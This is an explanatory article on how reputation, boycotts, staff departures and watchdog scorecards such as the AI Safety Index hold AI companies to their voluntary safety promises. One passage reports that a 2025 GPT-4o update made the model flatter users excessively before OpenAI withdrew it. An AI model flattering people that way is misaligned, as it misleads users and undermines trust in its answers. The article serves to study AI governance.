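# Reputational accountability and watchdog ratings of AI labs

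## What does it mean to hold an AI company to account through its reputation?

Reputational accountability means holding a powerful person or organisation to a standard through the damage to their reputation when the public learns they have breached it. In AI policy, the term covers the pressure that journalists, whistleblowers and campaign groups put on companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some outside groups act as watchdogs, monitoring the companies and publishing what they find, sometimes as a scorecard that rates several companies on the same criteria.

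Reputational pressure matters because most of the companies' safety promises are voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some safety practices legal requirements, but most practices remained voluntary. Where no law applies, a company that breaks a safety promise pays no fine, but it may still lose staff, customers, investors or allies in government.

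Political scientists use "accountability" more narrowly than most people do. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines it as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. This requires a standard, information about conduct, and a sanction. If an AI company promises to publish safety tests with every new model, that promise is the standard. If the company then releases a model without the tests, a reporter who notices can give the public the information, and a customer who cancels a contract over it imposes the sanction. If the reporter had missed the omission, or no customer had responded to it, the company would not have been held to account.

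This definition excludes coercion. It also excludes checks and balances, which stop an action beforehand by requiring someone else's consent. A regulator who must approve a model before release is a check. A newspaper that exposes a careless release contributes to accountability, which always works after the fact, although fear of exposure may deter the company in advance. This timing is a bigger problem for AI than for most industries, because the companies' safety promises concern dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, for which a cancelled contract is a poor remedy. Most of the benefit would have to come from deterrence, or from punishing a broken promise before it leads to harm.

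Grant and Keohane also require both sides to broadly accept that the standard is legitimate and that the judge has the right to judge. They say people may have that right because they handed over the power being judged or because its use affects them. Shareholders handed power to the AI company, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm gains at outsiders' expense. Everyone else can claim the right only because the company's actions affect them. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, calls accountability to those affected external accountability. Watchdogs try to enforce it, usually without anyone having elected them, and Grant and Keohane warn that campaign groups can misuse their influence too.

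### Seven ways of imposing a cost

Grant and Keohane identified seven mechanisms of accountability in their work on states, international bodies and multinational firms. They did not discuss AI; the last column below applies their scheme to AI companies.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | What the cost is | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of the organisation | Lost career opportunities | A chief executive demotes a manager who skipped a required safety test |
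| Supervisory | A body with authority over the organisation | Limits on action, loss of office | A trust or parent non-profit replaces the company's leadership |
| Fiscal | Funding agencies | A smaller budget | A government agency withholds a research grant |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from restricted authority to criminal penalties | A court penalises a company for breaking California's SB 53, a law on transparency about AI safety |
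| Market | Investors and consumers | Lost sales, scarcer or dearer capital | Business customers move to a rival's model |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Weaker ties and less support | Other companies stop sharing safety information with it |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Lost prestige and self-esteem | News of a broken promise embarrasses the company and its leaders |

The first four mechanisms depend mainly on delegated authority. Outsiders can use the last three without it, so Grant and Keohane expect global firms to be held accountable mostly through markets and reputation.

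Grant and Keohane use reputation in two senses. In the broad sense, it feeds the other six accountability mechanisms: courts, boards, funders and investors all take a company's reputation into account, so a damaging story can lead to a dismissal or a lost contract. In the narrow sense, reputation is a mechanism of its own, because a company may lose prestige when its conduct becomes widely known, even if nobody can sue it or cut off its money. They are not quite consistent about the narrow sense. In a note to their table, they limit it to cases where the other mechanisms are unavailable, but in the main text they allow it to operate alongside those mechanisms.

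Critical coverage can reduce a company's revenue only to the extent that its customers are able to leave. It can damage the company's prestige even if customers stay, but a chief executive can decide not to care about prestige. If a company changes course after criticism, outsiders will often struggle to tell whether its leaders were embarrassed or afraid of losing revenue.

Nike is probably Grant and Keohane's most useful case for thinking about AI. In the late 1990s activists attacked the company because its contractors used sweatshop labour. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but the activists appealed to a standard of fairness, and shoppers could act on it by buying other shoes. Grant and Keohane predict from such cases that reputation constrains media firms and brand-name firms in consumer markets more than it constrains anonymous firms. In support, Keohane cites studies of sweatshops,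 tankers and the environment that found brand-name corporations often behaved more responsibly than anonymous local firms in the same industry. Keohane suggests that even moderate damage to its reputation could lead a firm to build internal controls and become routinely more sensitive to outsiders.

If the prediction holds for AI companies, one with a famous chatbot is more exposed to harm from a scandal than one whose model runs unnamed inside other firms' products. How much harm either would suffer is a separate question that the prediction doesn't settle.

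Grant and Keohane argue that market, peer and reputational accountability all require transparency, but that transparency does not produce effective accountability without standards and sanctions. They add that power must be distributed so that people can fairly consistently impose sanctions on everyone who breaks the standard. In world politics, they consider information the easiest part to supply and sanctions the weakest, so much so that a very powerful state may escape them almost entirely.

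Public exposure also doesn't necessarily reveal the worst abuses, and fear of bad publicity can lead an organisation to make worse decisions. After critics attacked the World Bank for financing big dams, Grant and Keohane expected it to avoid even the dams worth building. An AI company that drew hostile headlines by publishing an alarming test result could similarly decide to publish less next time.

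### Accountability as a performance

*The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability* (Busuioc and Lodge, 2016) argues that public agencies and their overseers are both looking after their own reputations, each with its own audiences. Agencies give an account of themselves when doing so makes them look competent, and overseers demand one when staying silent would make them look negligent. The usual theory is that overseers want information to keep agencies under control, and agencies would prefer not to share it. Much of the evidence does not fit that theory, because agencies volunteer for scrutiny that no law requires and overseers often fail to read what they receive.

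In this theory, volunteering to be held to account is attractive because the volunteer picks the terms. The European Central Bank, with no formal duty to do so, arranged for its president to appear regularly before a committee of the European Parliament. The hearings constrained the bank little and may have prevented stricter oversight. The Parliament also gained, because it became the bank's recognised overseer. Busuioc and Lodge find similar behaviour among overseers. They cite research on inspectors who concentrated on incidents that people outside a facility would notice, because those could embarrass the inspectors.

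For AI, this suggests that a company will disclose most where it expects to look good, under rules it wrote, and that watchdogs will favour failures that are easy to see. But Busuioc and Lodge expect bodies whose main job is oversight, such as auditors and ombudsmen, to be more diligent than legislatures or the press, which have other tasks as well. A specialist AI watchdog resembles an auditor in this respect, so the second inference may apply less to it. Busuioc and Lodge also allow that self-presentation can produce real accountability as a by-product, partly because organisations find it hard to take back a concession.

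Both theories predict that a company with a good name to protect will respond to criticism, but they disagree about what it will change. If reputation works as discipline, the company brings its conduct closer to the standard. On Busuioc and Lodge's view, it changes whatever its audience can see. These predictions match only when the audience can see the conduct that matters, and outsiders mostly cannot see an AI company's internal testing and security. Busuioc and Lodge drew on other people's studies of government bodies, so their theory gives grounds for suspicion about AI companies but no direct evidence about them.

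### The promises AI companies have made

The standards that outsiders apply to AI companies come largely from the companies' own pledges. A pledge of this kind is a voluntary commitment, a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. The first prominent set dates from 21 July 2023, when the White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text is in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. The companies promised to:

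- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about managing risks with each other, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content
- report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses
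- prioritise research on risks to society
- build AI that helps with major social problems

These vary a lot in quality as standards. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report on a model, but it is nearly impossible to tell whether it has "prioritised" research on societal risks. The scope was also narrow. A legal note on JD Supra described the duties as non-binding and as applying only to generative models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time.

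The British government asked companies to publish their AI safety policies, and issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* to support the request. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to what the British and South Korean governments called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

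That last undertaking is a pause commitment. It is strong on paper, but the surrounding terms are looser. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. Outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the text doesn't assign any outside body to decide. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing them.

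People involved at the time disagreed somewhat about how much this could do. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. The same press release carried statements from people at 13 of the 16 companies, which is roughly what Busuioc and Lodge would predict. Anthropic's representative called the company "a safety-focused organization". If the brand-name prediction is right, a company that advertises itself this way also has more to lose if it later breaks its word.

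A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. According to Bengio and colleagues, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models that act with advanced autonomy. These frameworks rely heavily on if-then commitments, in which the company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as tighter security and real-time monitoring of use, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

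Companies differ in what they say they would do when a model crosses a threshold. In the versions Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI would require safeguards for a model with "High" capabilities and halt further development of a "Critical" one until its safeguards met a set standard. Meta would not release a model it rated "High" and would stop developing a "Critical" one. Cohere graded harms by likelihood and severity, and included everyday problems such as discriminatory outputs. Explicit numerical limits on risk are common in aviation and nuclear power but rare among AI companies.

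A company publishes a model card, or system card, with a particular model to report how it trained the model, what its pre-release tests found, and what limitations the model has. The card contains much of the information an outsider needs to check whether the company kept the promises in its framework, including whether it ran the tests it said it would, whether the results reached a threshold, and, if so, whether it then added the safeguards.

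The company writes both documents, and comparing them often doesn't show whether it kept its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. Bengio and colleagues note that there are no standardised external audits to make up for this. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not yet published a framework. Frameworks also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, so anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to a promise must first work out which version applied at the time.

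## How does a bad reputation cost an AI company anything?

Suppose an AI company has promised to finish its safety tests before releasing a model, and a rival is about to launch. If the company's leaders think only about money, they will keep the promise when the probability that a breach becomes known, multiplied by the loss that would follow, is greater than the gain from the breach. In symbols, they keep it if

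p × L > G

where p is the chance of exposure, L is the loss after exposure and G is the gain.

Suppose releasing early would earn a company $40 million, exposure of the breach would cost it $100 million, and the chance of exposure is 30%. The expected loss is $30 million, so the breach pays. If a watchdog starts checking every release and raises the chance of exposure to 50%, the expected loss rises to $50 million and the breach no longer pays. But if customers cannot easily leave, and this halves the loss from exposure to $50 million, the expected loss falls to $25 million and the breach pays again. To deter it, the watchdog would have to raise the chance of exposure above 80%, compared with 40% when customers could leave. If the loss from exposure were less than $40 million, even certain exposure would not deter the breach.

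Watchdogs and reporters mostly affect p. L depends on whether the people the company needs mind enough to withhold something. G may be very large in a close race, because an early release can win customers who then stay. But losing a few key researchers also does more harm in a close race, which gives the company a reason to avoid the breach.

### Staff and recruits

Employees often learn that their company is neglecting safety before anyone outside does, while recruits depend on what employees and reporters tell them. Both can refuse to work for the company, and their skills are scarce. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) relayed reports that OpenAI had offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in equity, to stop them joining a start-up founded by a former colleague.

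Some people have left AI companies over safety. The researcher Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and, on leaving, criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" first. It is much harder to tell how many others had the same motive. The best figures on moves between companies come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, and Zeki Data, a British data company. SignalFire measured how many of the employees each company hired over the previous two years were still there. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Zeki Data figures, which compare arrivals with departures among 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

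| Company | Recent hires retained (SignalFire, 2025) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, and put the ratio for DeepMind at almost 11 to 1. This could mean that researchers are punishing carelessness, since Anthropic presents itself as the safety-focused company, or that they want autonomy, a product that developers like, or shares in a fast-growing company. When departures from DeepMind mounted in 2026, five current and former employees attributed them to rivals' pay, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. Of those who left DeepMind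 in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

OpenAI, the company Leike criticised, was still hiring almost six people for each one who left in 2025, and its research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. The safety departures did not leave it short of engineers. It may have lost particular people it could not replace, but the published figures don't separate safety researchers from everyone else. Resigning in protest also removes the employees most likely to object next time.

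Secrecy may also drive staff away. DeepMind's staff losses coincided with stricter rules on publishing research, which reportedly made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in its products. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have put off academics. If so, the academics were probably thinking of their own careers, but a company that wants to recruit them still has a reason to be open about its research. Companies can make leaving harder, though. DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to paid non-compete clauses of six to twelve months.

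### Consumers

Consumers can withhold their subscriptions, attention and the data they generate only if they hear about a company's conduct and have an alternative. The largest test so far began at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US military just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal himself, so exposure was certain, which makes the episode a fairly clean test of L.

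Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower to show that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day on Saturday 28 February. One-star reviews rose 775%. US daily users fell 13% that day, though some of that may have been the usual weekend dip, and daily use was down only about 2% on the previous week. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on the Monday.

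The longer-run data are harder to interpret. Futurism reported Sensor Tower figures showing ChatGPT uninstalls 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. But ChatGPT also had far more users than a year earlier, so not all of that increase reflects anger. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), ChatGPT's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps fell to 38.7% in March, while Claude's rose from about 4% to 10%. This was ChatGPT's fourth monthly fall in a row, so the decline started well before the boycott.

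Other factors also helped Claude. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into Apple's top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. Claude's paying customers grew by roughly 75% between January and June, according to card data from about 28 million US consumers reported in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise to late January and February, mostly before OpenAI announced its deal, and credits new products and viral marketing along with the Pentagon dispute.

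QuitGPT, the campaign behind much of the boycott, claimed 2.5 million participants. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this total includes people who cancelled a subscription, people who pledged to stop using the app and people who only shared the news. Even if all 2.5 million had cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, about 3% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue that The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* gives for late 2025. The actual loss must have been much lower, because most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* puts paying consumers at 50 million of more than 900 million weekly users. Michigan Public (2026) cites bank data showing that only about 3% of US households were paying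 for any AI service in February.

The most direct evidence on cancellations is from YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which used email receipts to track more than 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. By the end of June 2026, 80.4% of those who had not also been paying for Claude still subscribed to ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had been paying for both. Of that second group, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. People who already had an alternative were more likely to drop ChatGPT, which fits the idea that sanctions depend on being able to leave. The data don't show that they left over the Pentagon contract, and without figures for an ordinary six months, it isn't possible to tell how many of the cancellations were unusual.

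OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that consumer use grew in every age group over the first quarter. OpenAI has an obvious interest in reporting growth, and only the last month of the quarter came after the boycott began. Still, none of the independent figures suggest a collapse. The boycott probably lost OpenAI some subscribers and helped a competitor. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) found that QuitGPT was still recruiting in June, after the first wave of news had passed.

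Reliance on the product may be one reason more people didn't leave. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the backlash against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. People who join such a protest are more attached than most users, so these shares don't represent customers in general. However, in a small survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), about 35% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would respond to a 25% price rise by switching to a competitor or giving up AI tools altogether.

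### Business customers and the brand-name prediction

A business that builds a model into its own products has to worry about leaks, unreliable answers and legal trouble, so it has good reason to vet its supplier. It can withhold contracts worth far more than a subscription, but usually not immediately. Willison notes that business customers tend to sign year-long deals, and the scandal may have faded by the time a deal comes up for renewal.

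There is little public evidence of businesses dropping an AI supplier because it broke a safety promise. In the best-known cancellation, the Pentagon instead moved to end its contract with Anthropic because the company would not lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Customers enforce their own standards, which may differ from those of watchdogs.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence. It scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, which allows a rough test of Grant and Keohane's prediction that reputation constrains famous consumer brands more than anonymous firms. The top three, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, whereas the prediction, if it held for disclosure, would have put companies with popular consumer products on top. The three averaged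 78, against 40.69 for all 13 companies. Midjourney, an image generator popular with consumers, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, tied for last place with 14.

So the prediction fails here, at least in its simple form. Business buyers may be more demanding than the general public because they can ask for documents before signing and have staff to read them. Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that scores depend heavily on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better. Only four of the 13 companies focus on businesses, and the fourth, Amazon, finished in the middle group.

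The test isn't entirely fair to Grant and Keohane either, since IBM is well known. Disclosure is also only one kind of conduct. A consumer company might disclose little about its training data and still be very careful to avoid scandals its users would notice.

### Regulators, peers and leaders

If regulators and legislators learn that voluntary promises are failing, they can stop leaving the industry alone. According to Wan and colleagues, policymakers drew on the first edition of the transparency index, from 2023, in the European Union's AI Act and in a transparency bill introduced in the US Congress. This is a real consequence of low scores, but a new disclosure law applies to high-scoring and low-scoring companies alike, so it gives each company only a weak reason to improve its own record.

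AI companies have a reason to care about each other's behaviour. Peers can withhold cooperation, shared safety information and a place in industry bodies. The only relevant pattern in the index is that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank and gain little from a high one. This is a plausible guess, but large companies in similar businesses might score similarly without any pressure from each other. Competitors have probably done more damage by taking advantage of bad news than by withdrawing cooperation. For example, Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

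Leaders may also dislike being thought badly of, even when it has no other consequences for them. That dislike can influence them only if they learn that people whose opinion they value disapprove. Futurism reported that Altman later called the Pentagon deal "opportunistic and sloppy", which sounds like embarrassment. But customers were publicly deleting his company's app, so he also had commercial reasons to say it.

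### Investors and harm to outsiders

Investors will penalize an AI company for a bad reputation only if they learn something that changes their view of its future profits. They can then refuse to fund it or demand a larger stake for the same money. OpenAI looked exposed to this in 2026. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned that it might be unable to pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grew much faster, which made losing subscribers expensive. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning to sell shares to the public. None of this shows that any investor withheld money over safety, and private companies have no daily share price that would reveal a loss of confidence.

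Older industries have better data. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, asked how much companies lost when the public learned that they had broken environmental law. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the study, gives the design and numbers. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. For each, Karpoff and his co-authors measured the company's abnormal return, meaning the movement in its share price beyond what the wider market would explain, over two days around the first press report. They then compared the loss with the legal penalties, which they could document for 148 cases. Any loss beyond the legal penalties is an estimate of the damage to reputation:

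reputational loss = fall in market value − legal penalties

Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the first report was an allegation and 1.58% when it was a formal charge. In the cases with penalty data, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the average bill for clean-up and compliance was $93.6 million, both in 2000 dollars. These legal costs together averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, but share values in the same cases fell by only 0.62%, which left no loss to attribute to reputation. When the researchers excluded cases that first reached the press at settlement, reputation accounted for about 20.5% of the loss, but that share was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Companies that faced larger fines or damages lost more market value, while the type of harm made no detectable difference.

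Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. With more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, found that share prices fell significantly on news of environmentally irresponsible behaviour between 1980 and 2009. Karpoff and his co-authors also found falls, so her result would contradict theirs only if the falls she found were larger than the legal costs investors expected.

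The usual explanation is that the victims of pollution are not the company's trading partners. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, gave the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they don't buy electroplating, and it doesn't make the product any worse for the customers who do. Fraud is different because it cheats the people the company needs to keep dealing with. In cases of fraud against private parties, lost reputation made up more than 90% of the total penalty, according to the same paper. For accounting fraud, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found a reputational loss more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

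Many of the dangers that AI safety frameworks cover look more like pollution than fraud. The victims of a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help might never have used the chatbot. If markets treat such risks as they treated pollution, a company that puts outsiders at risk will lose roughly what the law makes it pay. The law makes it pay nothing for breaking a purely voluntary promise, so L would be close to zero, and a watchdog could raise the chance of exposing a broken promise to 100% without deterring anyone.

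That is probably too pessimistic. AI researchers are trading partners too, and a company cannot replace them as easily as an electroplater replaces a supplier. A company caught lying about its safety tests also gives its customers reason to doubt its other claims, which makes the case more like fraud. Some ChatGPT users did leave over a military contract whose most likely victims were other people, though the dispute was partly about domestic surveillance, which could have affected the users themselves.

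Users seem to focus more on some harms than others. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracked discussion on a large online forum for ChatGPT users. The share of posts raising ethical, legal or copyright concerns fell from 2.3% to 0.7%, while the share about privacy, such as leaks of personal data, rose from 0.8% to 2.6%. The share about wider social impacts and controversies barely changed, from 4.5% to 4.4%, so users had not lost interest in social issues altogether.

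OpenAI has acted quickly when its own users complained. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter people so excessively that many found it unusable, and, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts, OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. Restoring the previous version also cost OpenAI little money. Because G was small and L was large and immediate, this was about the easiest case for reputational pressure.

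## Who grades AI companies on safety, and what grades do they give?

Outsiders are more likely to notice a broken safety promise if somebody checks every company regularly than if they wait for a leak. In the last section's terms, a scorecard raises p, the chance of exposure. It also puts rival companies in one table, so a recruit or business customer who dislikes one company's record can see whether another's is better.

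Non-profits and university researchers produce most of the scorecards, which measure different things. The Future of Life Institute grades a company's safety practices as a whole, while SaferAI grades only its written safety framework. One academic project scores how much companies disclose, and another scores whether they have kept their promises to the White House. Other groups test the models themselves by attacking them. A company can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another without either score being wrong.

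### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest of these scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technology, published it in July 2026 and still listed it as the latest edition in early December.

It covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly because they had built some of the most capable models, according to rankings from Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The institute also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten when it chose the companies.

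The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): how thoroughly the company tests its main model for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test it too
- Current Harms (9): results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, safety incidents and military use
- Safety Frameworks (4): how well the published framework identifies, measures and manages severe risks
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities
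- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10): what the company publishes, which voluntary schemes it has joined and how it lobbies on safety laws

The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from model cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey about things companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, though xAI had answered earlier surveys.

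Replying to the survey helps a company's grade because it is one of the Information Sharing indicators. Another is endorsement of an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and controllable. A small part of the grade therefore depends on cooperation with the institute and agreement with a policy position.

Chinese companies are hard to compare with American ones because they face more binding rules and make fewer voluntary promises. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese law relevant to each domain and let them decide how much credit a company deserved for operating under it.

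The seven reviewers were the AI researchers David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. They worked from written scales that set absolute standards, so the best company in a domain doesn't automatically get an A. In Existential Safety, for example, a C means a basic strategy with few technical or measurable safeguards. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator within a domain should count.

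The institute then turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F, and took averages twice:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

The second step gives every domain the same weight, however many indicators it contains. If a reviewer counted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in Existential Safety would make up about 4% of a company's overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing less than 2%. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from seven people who agreed or from a split between Bs and Ds.

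The institute also converts the final score back into a letter, and its published grades are consistent with always rounding down. In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. In July 2026 it scored 2.28 and got a C, because a C+ is worth 2.3. Anthropic's 2.66 was just short of the 2.7 needed for a B−.

The way the institute converts scores to letters affects the headlines. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) led with the finding that no company had beaten a C+. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B−, OpenAI would keep its C+, and only Mistral would fail. When two companies are close, their numerical scores are a better guide than their letter grades.

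| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
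| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Two grades in the institute's commentary differ from this table. OpenAI's overall grade appears once as a C+, and the best Existential Safety grade is given as a C−.

Existential Safety is the weakest domain. Reviewers thought even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for controlling far more capable AI. Those companies scored above the rest because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. The institute had counted 46 relevant safety publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the other four companies.

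In Risk Assessment, companies differ mostly in how much testing they report. On biological and chemical weapons, the evidence sheet lists five kinds of test for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and nine for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral models, it says only "Not Mentioned". But according to the institute, no company had run a controlled trial to see whether the model under review made people better at causing harm, and almost none had let independent experts review its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its staff had begun using the model widely.

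The companies ranked differently in the Current Harms domain. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C−, well ahead of Meta's D−, although neither Z.ai nor Alibaba has a safety framework. Alibaba did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers expected, while a jury had found against Meta for $375 million over children's safety. xAI failed this domain after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including children.

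Only five of the nine companies had published a safety framework. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause commitments. Grades were highest for Information Sharing. In that category, Anthropic was the only company to publish both a description of how its models should behave and its chatbot's standing instructions.

### From a whistleblowing policy to a letter grade

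The Index's appendix contains the evidence that reviewers saw, so readers can follow a single indicator through to the grade. Governance and Accountability has four indicators: the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy, how much of that policy is public, how the company has treated employees who raised concerns, and the company's legal structure.

The institute judged each policy's quality by scoring it from 0 to 10 on 29 features. It took most of them from an international standard, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and added some specific to AI. A company got 0 for any feature on which the institute had no information.

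For Meta, the institute had a public harassment policy, a code of conduct and the company's survey answers. The code refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but outsiders can't read it. Meta's marks, averaged within each group of features, were:

| Group | Features | Meta's average | Examples of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6.9 | 10 for offering several channels, 0 for anonymous two-way contact with investigators |
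| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 5.7 | 10 for listing banned forms of retaliation, 0 for exempting safety reports from non-disparagement agreements |
| Investigations | 5 | 1.6 | 5 for well-resourced investigators, 0 for a right of appeal |
| Quality control | 5 | 2.0 | 10 for staff training, 0 for outside certification |
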